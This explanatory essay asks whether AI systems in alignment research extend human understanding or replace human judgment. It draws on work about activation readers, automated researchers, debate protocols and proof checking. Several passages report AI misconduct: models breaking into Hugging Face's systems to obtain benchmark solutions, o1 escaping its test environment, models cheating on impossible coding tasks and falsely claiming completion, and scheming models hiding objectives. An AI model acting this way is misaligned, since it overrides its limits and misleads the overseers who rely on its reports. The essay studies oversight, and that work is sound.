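# Tools that extend human understanding and agents that replace human judgment in alignment research

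## Tools that extend understanding and agents that replace judgment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave in the ways people want. The problem is pressing because people delegate more and more consequential tasks to these systems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the systems also work at a pace and scale that make them hard to supervise. Alignment researchers look for training methods that produce better-behaved models, test whether the methods worked, and judge from the results whether a new model is safe to release. AI can help them inspect and check more for themselves, or it can give them conclusions that they have to take on trust.

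These systems are mostly language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model is a neural network, a very large stack of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text. Then, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes, they adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters, or another model, prefer. To turn input text into output text, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these to neural activity in a brain, and they are similarly hard to read.

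The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *AI Agents and the Law* uses it to mean an artificial entity that acts on an objective to change its environment. In practice, an AI agent is usually a language model with access to other software. It runs code, reads the result and goes on to the next step with little human direction.

### One question, two kinds of answer

A laboratory might want to know whether its new model is hiding an objective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues one.

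The laboratory could give the question to a system that runs experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built one called CHIVE, in which an AI agent picks out an unexpected behaviour in a model, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 response in 30, so the names had caused the error. The same method can be used to test for hidden objectives, though this case didn't involve one. If researchers suspect that a model secretly favours one company's products, the agent can swap the company's name in the prompt and count again. A researcher can then use the agent's record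 to see the one thing that changed between each pair of prompts and rerun the comparison.

Alternatively, the laboratory could use an activation oracle, a language model that takes in another model's activations and a question in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes this design. The researcher feeds in activations from the suspect model, asks whether it has an undisclosed goal, and gets back "no". The answer may well be right. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot for the relevant concept could also answer "no", and the researcher would see no difference.

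Whether a system extends understanding or replaces judgment depends on whether a person who has used it can say why the conclusion holds and would notice if it were false. The system is a tool that extends understanding if it gives the person the means to inspect or check a claim for themselves, and an agent that replaces judgment if the person can only accept or reject the conclusion, with no way to check the grounds for it.

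Both parts matter, because a fluent explanation can satisfy the first without satisfying the second. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of current alignment methods, notes that the explanations AI models give are often not guaranteed to reflect the process behind the decision. Someone who has read such an explanation can repeat its reasons, but would repeat them just as readily if they were wrong.

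The test classifies uses, so the same product can fall on either side. Every CHIVE investigation yields both a written explanation and the experiments behind it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the explanations as often compelling but expect many of them to be partly wrong, so they take all their evaluation labels from the measured outcomes. A reader who reruns the experiments is using CHIVE as a tool, while one who stops at the explanation has let it replace their own judgment. Similarly, a researcher who treats an activation oracle's "yes" as a lead, and searches the model's transcripts for behaviour that would confirm it, is no longer relying on the oracle's judgment.

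A person's ability to check a claim is also a matter of degree. They may be able to check half of it, or they could check all of it if they had a month to spare, or they could check it only with training that most of their colleagues lack.

### Five systems under the test

A search engine helps users understand the pages it shows them, because they can read an argument and say why they believe it. But if the engine omits the one paper that refutes the argument, they can't tell from the screen that anything is missing.

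A proof assistant can meet one part of the test without meeting the other. Proof assistants, such as Lean, are software that checks each step of a formal proof written by people or AI systems. The software rejects invalid steps, so it would almost certainly catch a false proof. But an accepted proof may run to thousands of lines, and a user who has read none of them knows that the theorem holds without being able to say why. The software still counts as a tool because the user can check the claim, but the check covers only the exact version that someone formalised.

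Interpretability displays, which try to make a network's internal computation visible, are harder to grade. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one recent kind, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It pairs two language models. The first turns an activation *h* into an English description, and the second turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild the original activation. The autoencoders in the study recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts them with sparse autoencoders, an older method that splits activations into learned components which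 researchers have to label afterwards. In a natural language autoencoder, the English description takes the place of those components.

The result is easy to read, and sometimes it leads to something a person can verify. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found malformed examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They could then explain why the model switched languages, and anyone with access to the data could check the evidence.

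The descriptions alone would not have been enough. The training objective does not require them to be true, and some are false. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether natural language autoencoders and two other activation-reading tools helped an AI agent predict how a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. With any of the three, the agent predicted no better than it did from reading the transcript alone. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it stated a causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. An interpretability display therefore works best as a source of hypotheses, and someone who treats its text as a finding is closer to the position of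 the oracle's user.

An AI critic is a model that reviews code or an argument and lists faults. Some of its remarks are easier to check than others. A programmer can test in a minute whether a function crashes on an empty list, but it takes expertise to assess a remark that an experiment's design is weak. When the critic lists no faults, it implies that the work is sound but gives the person who did the work nothing to inspect.

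The autonomous researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction, usually scores lowest, although much depends on the task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents that worked on ten known failures and compares them with 28 people experienced in AI safety research. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure success in mitigating each failure, so an outsider can rerun the measurement and catch a false score. But the paper acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. The study also measured side effects only on mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so it could have missed damage to other abilities.

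Bowkis and colleagues describe this difference as one between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people may still judge them easily, as when they say whether a picture contains a bus. The problem lies with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of experimental results implies about the safety of a new model, which is also the judgment the laboratory most needs.

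### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that computers should extend human understanding is much older than alignment research. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, "to gain comprehension to suit his particular needs", and to derive solutions. He treated comprehension as a goal in its own right. He gave the example of an architect working at a display screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect specifies walls and floors, and the clerk draws them. The clerk also computes that a window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect can then move the window or the road.

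Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and that person's equipment, language and working methods, rather than just the machine. He counted training among the means of augmentation. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. The hope is that human expertise might keep pace with machines this way, because better tools make people better at building tools.

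The word "tool" became prominent in the debate about AI risk half a century later. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised a charity that hoped to make advanced AI safe by designing its goals correctly. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from that plan above 90 per cent, even if a hundred experts had checked the argument for the design. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai that a proof of safety might be wrong, or might formalise the wrong notion of safety, as often happens in cryptography. As an alternative he proposed "tool AI", which he defined by contrast with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays a summary of the calculation, including the likely intermediate outcomes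 and other high-scoring actions. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one, but lets the driver ignore it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the charity in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he recast the proposal as a "planning Oracle". The new name points to a gap in Karnofsky's distinction between showing and doing, because a program that only shows a plan can still show one that nobody is able to evaluate. A driver who distrusts a route can try another one tomorrow, but a laboratory that follows a displayed plan for aligning a powerful system may not get a second attempt. Karnofsky's summary of intermediate outcomes helps somewhat, but only if people can understand it and check its accuracy.

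Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen approached the subject through interface design. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), they distinguished outsourcing a piece of thinking to a computer from changing the operations people think with, and they classed AI "oracles" as outsourcing. Their main example was a tool for designing typefaces. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts represents each 64-by-64-pixel character with 40 numbers instead of 4,096. The user picks some bold fonts and some that are not bold. The program averages the 40 numbers over each group and subtracts the non-bold average from the bold one to get a "bolding vector". Adding a little of this vector to any other font makes it bolder.

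The result is better than simple thickening. As the letter "A" gets heavier, its crossbar moves down and keeps the enclosed space open, as in many professionally designed fonts. With practice, a user can learn to think in terms of such operations, much as people do with a spreadsheet. But Carter and Nielsen conceded that the principle about enclosed space stays implicit in the network, and that models of this kind also learn errors. In some face-editing models, adding a smile makes a face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men were smiling in the training pictures. Fluency with a tool therefore does not satisfy the test on its own, because a person can be fluent while misunderstanding what the tool does.

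"Microscope AI" takes the idea further. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his account of the thinking of Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Developers would train a network to predict some body of data and use interpretability tools to study what it had learned, instead of training an agent to act in the world. Linguists, for example, could study the knowledge of language implicit in a network like Google Translate's, rather than just use its translations, and would never need to deploy the network.

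Of the four proposals, this one depends most on human understanding, and Olah himself doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* presents his hypothesis that networks become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, because their concepts get crisper, and harder again beyond it, as the concepts become alien. If the hypothesis is right, these tools would help most up to about human level, and people would have to work ever harder for each insight after that.

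### Two distinctions that look similar

A system can replace human judgment without taking any actions, though people often equate judgment-replacing systems with agentic software. The activation oracle, for example, only answers questions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025 as a fully non-agentic system that would explain the world by Bayesian inference without pursuing goals. One suggested use is to have such a system rule on whether experiments proposed by another system are safe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the proposal and offers theorems to show that a filter of this kind cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. People who rely on the filter need a way to notice its failures, and its lack of goals does not give them one. CHIVE's investigator, by contrast, is an agent, but it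 produces experiments that anyone with access to the model can repeat, at a cost of roughly one to two dollars per investigation.

This distinction can also be confused with whether a human is in the loop. A person can be in the loop and understand very little of what passes through it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation in which AI agents invent the research methods and increasingly write the overall safety assessments, using less and less familiar concepts, while people set direction and allocate resources much as a funding body does. People would still approve every decision, but they might be unable to evaluate the arguments for it. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal for alignment researchers to work closely with language models, sets a higher standard than human involvement. Its tools should extend the user's agency and increase the user's understanding of the model.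 People can still check the results of a fully automated process. For example, a mathematician can check a proof that a program found with nobody watching.

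## Arguments for and against delegating alignment research to AI

Someone usually has to interpret the results of alignment research, and few people do this work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. That is a small fraction of AI research, most of which aims to make models faster, cheaper and more capable.

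### The case for delegation

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a way around the shortage in *alignment mvp* (2022). "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's version is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. People would build this system, use it to align its successor, and continue from there, instead of solving the whole problem themselves.

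Leike thought this was feasible because the system could be useful despite serious limitations. It would not need access to the open internet, or to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try more ideas in parallel. It could even leave out relevant information, as long as its output was sometimes useful. An organisation short of researchers could then make more progress by buying computing power. Leike conceded that a system able to do alignment experiments might speed up AI development even more than alignment research, because the two kinds of work are so similar. But he expected AI to automate machine-learning research anyway.

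In 2023 OpenAI gave a team co-led by Leike the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said he wanted to offload as many of the team's tasks as possible to AI. The team later disbanded, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

Leike's proposal relies on the claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. He asked what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. The benefit of having so many ideas depends almost entirely on how well people can pick out the good ones. Suppose that 100 of the million are sound, and that reviewers accept 90 of these but also 1 per cent of the unsound ones. They would accept about 10,000 unsound ideas, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the accepted ideas would be sound. If they wrongly accepted only one unsound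 idea in a million, they would accept 90 sound ideas and about one unsound one. Leike replied to doubts about people's ability to check ideas that those who can't recognise a good proposal from an AI can't recognise one from a colleague either, so the same weakness would hold back human research.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) accepted this only in part. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but may have none about an AI system. Carlsmith still supported delegation, mainly because of time. If AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI, capabilities could advance very quickly while safety research still waits for people, who are slower and scarcer. Unless the alignment problem turns out to be easy, or someone holds capabilities back, the researchers run out of time. He also argued that Leike's route can't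 be harder than leaving everything to people. Anyone who could align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could also align a system that works at the level of a top researcher, and would then have its help with the rest.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about delegating research that people can test by experiment or check by formal methods. The easiest work to evaluate has a number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary science takes more judgment, but scientists can use experiments and proofs to correct their mistakes, and they have a strong record of reaching agreement. He puts much of alignment research in this second group. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that the training hid the cheating without removing it. Conceptual research includes philosophy,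 much thinking about the future, overall safety strategies, and arguments that a model is safe to deploy. In this kind of research, people have to act before they can check the answer, and they often still disagree after debating it.

Carlsmith's plan is to automate the testable work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, a laboratory could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could recover them with the model's help. Success would be evidence that the laboratory's methods help people judge work outside their expertise. Carlsmith expects such methods to have limits, and doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided among them.

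### Keeping people in charge of the thinking

*Cyborgism* starts from the same shortage of research time but proposes a different division of labour. A person sets the goals and decides which of the model's outputs to pursue. The model is ideally a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The main example is Loom, an interface that displays a model's output as a branching tree. A researcher writes a paragraph, generates several continuations, prunes those that stray from the point and continues from the most promising. With practice, the researcher learns how the model responds to different prompts.

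This division suited the GPT models of early 2023. They did not reliably pursue goals, drifted off topic in long documents, had no information about their current situation beyond the prompt, and behaved erratically. *Cyborgism* treats these traits as useful. A model that drifts is easy to redirect, and one with no memory of the past week's work can approach a problem afresh. Fixing these traits would also give the models the capabilities they lacked to be dangerous autonomous agents.

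Developers have since supplied most of the properties that earlier models lacked. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, gained the privileges to reach a machine with internet access, and worked out that the company Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions. They then broke into its systems. The premises that models have weak goals and poor coherence clearly no longer hold. Nor does the premise that they lack grounding, since current models can operate computers and look things up for themselves. It is less clear whether they are robust. Transformer reports that models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are, and that Claude Opus 4.5 has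 overlooked glaring problems that it identified at once when a user asked about them.

Alignment researchers can therefore no longer hope that using base models will keep the missing pieces missing. They can still have reasons to steer the work themselves, because an agent's preferences remain hidden inside its network. But *Cyborgism* also identifies a way its own method could undermine itself. Every choice a researcher makes in a program like Loom records human judgment, and a developer could train a model on those records to make the choices instead.

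### The limits of tools

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that even good tools can speed up research only so much, because a person still has to do the hardest thinking. Google's search engine helped scientists without making them a hundred times more productive. He thought AI tools might double the pace of work on the hard problems, or at best make it 5 to 10 times faster. He also expected most toolmakers to solve the wrong problems, because few of them had worked on alignment. In his own work, coding an experiment took hours to days, while deciding which experiment would be useful took weeks to months. If the decision takes 20 working days and the coding takes two, a tool that did the coding instantly would save only about 9 per cent of the time.

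Wentworth's remedy was to build tools for the slow part, such as displays of the constraints that an expert would otherwise have to keep in mind. His estimates also predate agents that can run whole experiments. But better agents do not remove the bottleneck, which follows from a rule in computing called Amdahl's law. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that people must still put in at their own speed, and suppose that AI does everything else *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

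1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If people must do 20 per cent of the work and AI does the rest 10 times faster, the project goes 3.6 times faster. If AI is 100 times faster, the project goes 4.8 times faster. The speedup can never exceed 5 times, because a project that used to take 100 days still needs 20 days of human work even if the AI finishes its part instantly. The project could go 50 times faster only if people did 2 per cent of the work or less.

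Tools can raise the ceiling by reducing the share of work that people do. If a better display cuts those 20 days of human work to 5, the ceiling rises from 5 to 20, and people still do the checking. Another option, which Carlsmith suggests, is to let automated research run ahead while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This removes the delay but leaves a backlog of unreviewed work. If agents produce 50 times as much research as before and people can review only 5 times as much, nine-tenths goes unreviewed. How fast alignment research needs to go also depends on how fast capabilities advance. Carlsmith points out that developers have trouble evaluating AI's work on capabilities too, and that this should slow them down somewhat.

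In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses the same law to argue that people will not stay involved in decisions for long. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. A rival firm that removes the person does not face this limit. Human involvement can also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

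Gwern adds that agents should be more intelligent than tools in Karnofsky's sense. An agent can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on it. It can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool without these choices. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs get more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

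Events have largely supported this objection to Karnofsky's proposal. The objection is weaker against tools that extend understanding, since an agent like CHIVE's can still return experiments that a person can rerun. But the competitive pressure remains, because a laboratory can save time by skipping the rerun. Chess players could also see from the results when human advice had started to lose games, whereas a laboratory that dropped its human reviewers might have no comparable evidence that it had been right to do so.

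### How honest research could mislead

The most detailed case against delegation comes from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that even if research agents are not scheming, they could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment. In the plan they examine, people and agents jointly estimate the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the laboratory deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

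Delegating alignment research to AI is risky partly because the research includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A team that wants a more capable model can measure its progress with a benchmark, but alignment researchers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm just to see what it does. They test its honesty, experiment on weaker models or examine its activations, and then have to judge how well the results predict its behaviour in the real world. People can be systematically wrong about such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 corrected them. Their mistake did little harm, but a laboratory that deploys a misaligned model because of a wrong assessment may have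 no chance to correct the error.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors will be harder to find, partly because developers train agents to win human approval. When human raters notice a mistake, they mark the work down, and the agent learns to avoid mistakes of that kind. It doesn't learn to avoid the mistakes they miss, and may learn to repeat them, so the mistakes that remain after training are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

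Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and infer the test's purpose. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that. Other clues could be much subtler, since models can sometimes identify a text's author from slight features of the writing.

In other cases, more careful review would not help, because reviewers could not follow the argument well enough to find its errors. A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read.

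Even if every study is sound, people can go wrong in combining them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models behave, and all mislead if it is false. If that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10 per cent, roughly 17,000 times higher.

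The danger is easy to miss because each paper can look as reliable as before. If each paper has a 22 per cent chance of misleading when the assumption is true, its overall chance stays at about 30 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3), so a reviewer who assesses the papers one at a time would find nothing unusual. More papers would not help, because even with a hundred studies that rest on the same assumption, there would still be at least a 10 per cent chance that all of them mislead.

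Human researchers also share assumptions, but copies of one AI system share their weights and training data as well. The copies can produce far more papers than people can, which makes the connections between papers harder to trace. An agent could pick out the few most important papers for people to read, but people would then have to trust its judgment.

Some evidence already supports part of this argument. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples. In these cases, though, the researchers knew that the tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their claim that AI errors will become harder to spot than human ones is a prediction. It also depends on human reviewers'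 error rates, which experiments have begun to measure.

Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual work, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of this themselves for a first automated researcher of human-level ability. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about later generations, when the agents would assemble the assessments as well. One remedy they suggest is for an agent to periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to trace. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the whole body of research.

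### What people still check

How much research people delegate to AI matters less than what they can still check afterwards. *Automation collapse* (Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, 2024) separates levels of automation by what people can still check.

| Level | What AI supplies | What people check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Details within a safety method that people designed | The method, and whether the details could make it unsafe |
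| 2 | The method itself | Test results from the models it produces |
| 3 | The method, new experiments and the reasoning behind them | The reasoning and experiments, as well as the results |
| 4 | All of the above, and the verdict | Nothing: they trust the AI to know when it is right |

Level 2 looks attractive because people can leave the inventing to AI and just look at the results. Suppose an agent devises a new training method, and a model trained with it passes a thousand honesty tests. The developers still need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed. They could study what the agent did and why it ought to work, but that is level 3. Otherwise they need an argument that their whole arrangement of agent, workspace and tests would expose any unsafe model. If they have one, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves and left AI to fill in the details, which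 is level 1. This is the "collapse" of the title. Irving and colleagues still think level 2 could be useful, since AI could speed up the work a great deal. But people would have to justify the arrangement as carefully as any method of their own.

Level 3 avoids the collapse by requiring more of the people who check the work. For example, an agent might present a "honeypot", a staged situation that tempts a model to misbehave, in which the prompt looks natural and the model's response looks damning. But the agent may have searched through many paraphrases of a harmless prompt to find the one odd wording that triggered that response. A reader who sees only the final prompt could easily mistake a rare glitch for a hidden motive. To tell the difference, the reader would need to know how the agent found the prompt.

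Transformer places present uses of AI, such as coding experiments and monitoring other models, at level 1. The agents that worked on ten known alignment failures came closer to level 2, since they developed the fixes, and benchmarks measured the results. Only level 4 replaces human judgment by design, but level 3 largely does so too when people can't follow the reasoning.

### Buying time for human research

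If human checking limits the speed of alignment research, another option is to slow down other AI research. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. They did not call for a pause, and they disagree about how useful such tools would be. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google, a signatory, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support.

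In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers used the time to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A second essay in November proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If tools made alignment research five times faster, researchers could do in 90 days what would otherwise take about 15 months.

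Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on a trial basis. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

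## Which claims can be checked without trusting their source

Some claims take almost no time to check, even if the answer was hard to find. Factoring 8051 by hand is tedious, because someone who tries the prime numbers in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. But once somebody writes down 83 × 97, a single multiplication is enough to check the answer, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI system that nobody trusts.

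The pair of factors is a certificate, which is an object supplied with a claim so that a simple procedure can confirm the claim, regardless of who produced it. People can then delegate the search for an answer and still judge the answer themselves.

### Why "no" is harder to certify than "yes"

In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes-answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. Nothing may pass the check when the answer is no. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Examples include whether a number has a factor other than 1 and itself, and whether a list of conditions can all be true at once.

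If the conditions can't all be true, there is no example to show. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small case with two statements, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

If *x* is false, condition 1 requires *y* to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false, so *x* must be true. But if *x* is true, conditions 3 and 4 contradict each other in the same way. A written version of this argument is a certificate that no solution exists. Each step names the conditions it uses, so a program can check the certificate without searching.

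Here the argument saves little work, since there are only four combinations to try. With 300 statements there are 2³⁰⁰, more than the atoms in the observable universe. Some problems of that size have short refutations, but nobody knows a format that keeps the refutation short in every case, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

A prompt that makes an AI model lie is close to proof that the model can lie, because anyone with access to the model can run the prompt and read the answer. The claim that no prompt makes it lie is much harder to prove. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so a search that finds no lie has covered almost none of them.

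### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a powerful prover that it does not trust. This works for some claims that have no known short certificate. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

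In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. To check an untrusted prover's answer, the verifier must do short calculations correctly, ask questions the prover can't predict, and have an exact mathematical description of the problem. Nobody has such a description for the question of whether a contract is fair.

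*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that theorists deal with such questions by representing human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's result does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, but debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, does carry over. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If one says that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are sound, the other names a clause that it says is flawed, and the judge reads only that clause. With ideal debaters, debate also covers all of PSPACE.

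The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect. At the time, nobody had proved that any problem a computer can solve quickly needs more than about log₂ *n* + 6 bits, where *n* is the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, this is about 26 bits.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues list three about the debaters: they have equal abilities, they have the right incentives, and one of them is truthful. The judge can be far weaker than the debaters but has to get the last small question right. In the theory it always does, because the oracle's answers define what is true. Real judges may be systematically wrong even about small questions, as Bowkis and colleagues fear for fuzzy tasks, and the theorems don't guarantee correct results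 when that happens.

Debate is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts so that neither debater can find the one that is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by having the second debater estimate how likely each part is to be true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that this method's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and offer a simpler protocol that works for each individual question.

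In one example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the first debater, Alice, says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has a more than one in four chance of finding one she is wrong about. After 20 independent picks, the chance that he has missed every time is only about 0.3 per cent.

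If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Random checking avoids more work when each paper's correctness needs its own argument. If there are three levels of argument, and each argument splits into 99 parts, a full search would cover 970,299 parts, while Bob's random choices would lead him to a flaw about once in 64 attempts.

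Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, so further progress would require knowing something about how people judge. Chen and colleagues show that a similar restriction can remove the need for a second debater. If a conclusion still holds when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, a verifier can question one prover and spot-check a few of the answers.

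### How a proof assistant works

One false step invalidates a mathematical proof, so proof assistants check every step.

Given a statement in the proof assistant's formal language, a person, an AI system or a small program called a tactic searches for a proof. The search can use any method, including guesswork, as long as it produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a very simple language. The kernel, the small part of the software that decides whether to accept a proof, then checks the term against the rules of logic. Lean's reference manual points out that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, meaning the system's guarantee never to accept a false claim.

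The claim about 8051 takes three lines in Lean:

```lean
theorem composite_8051 :
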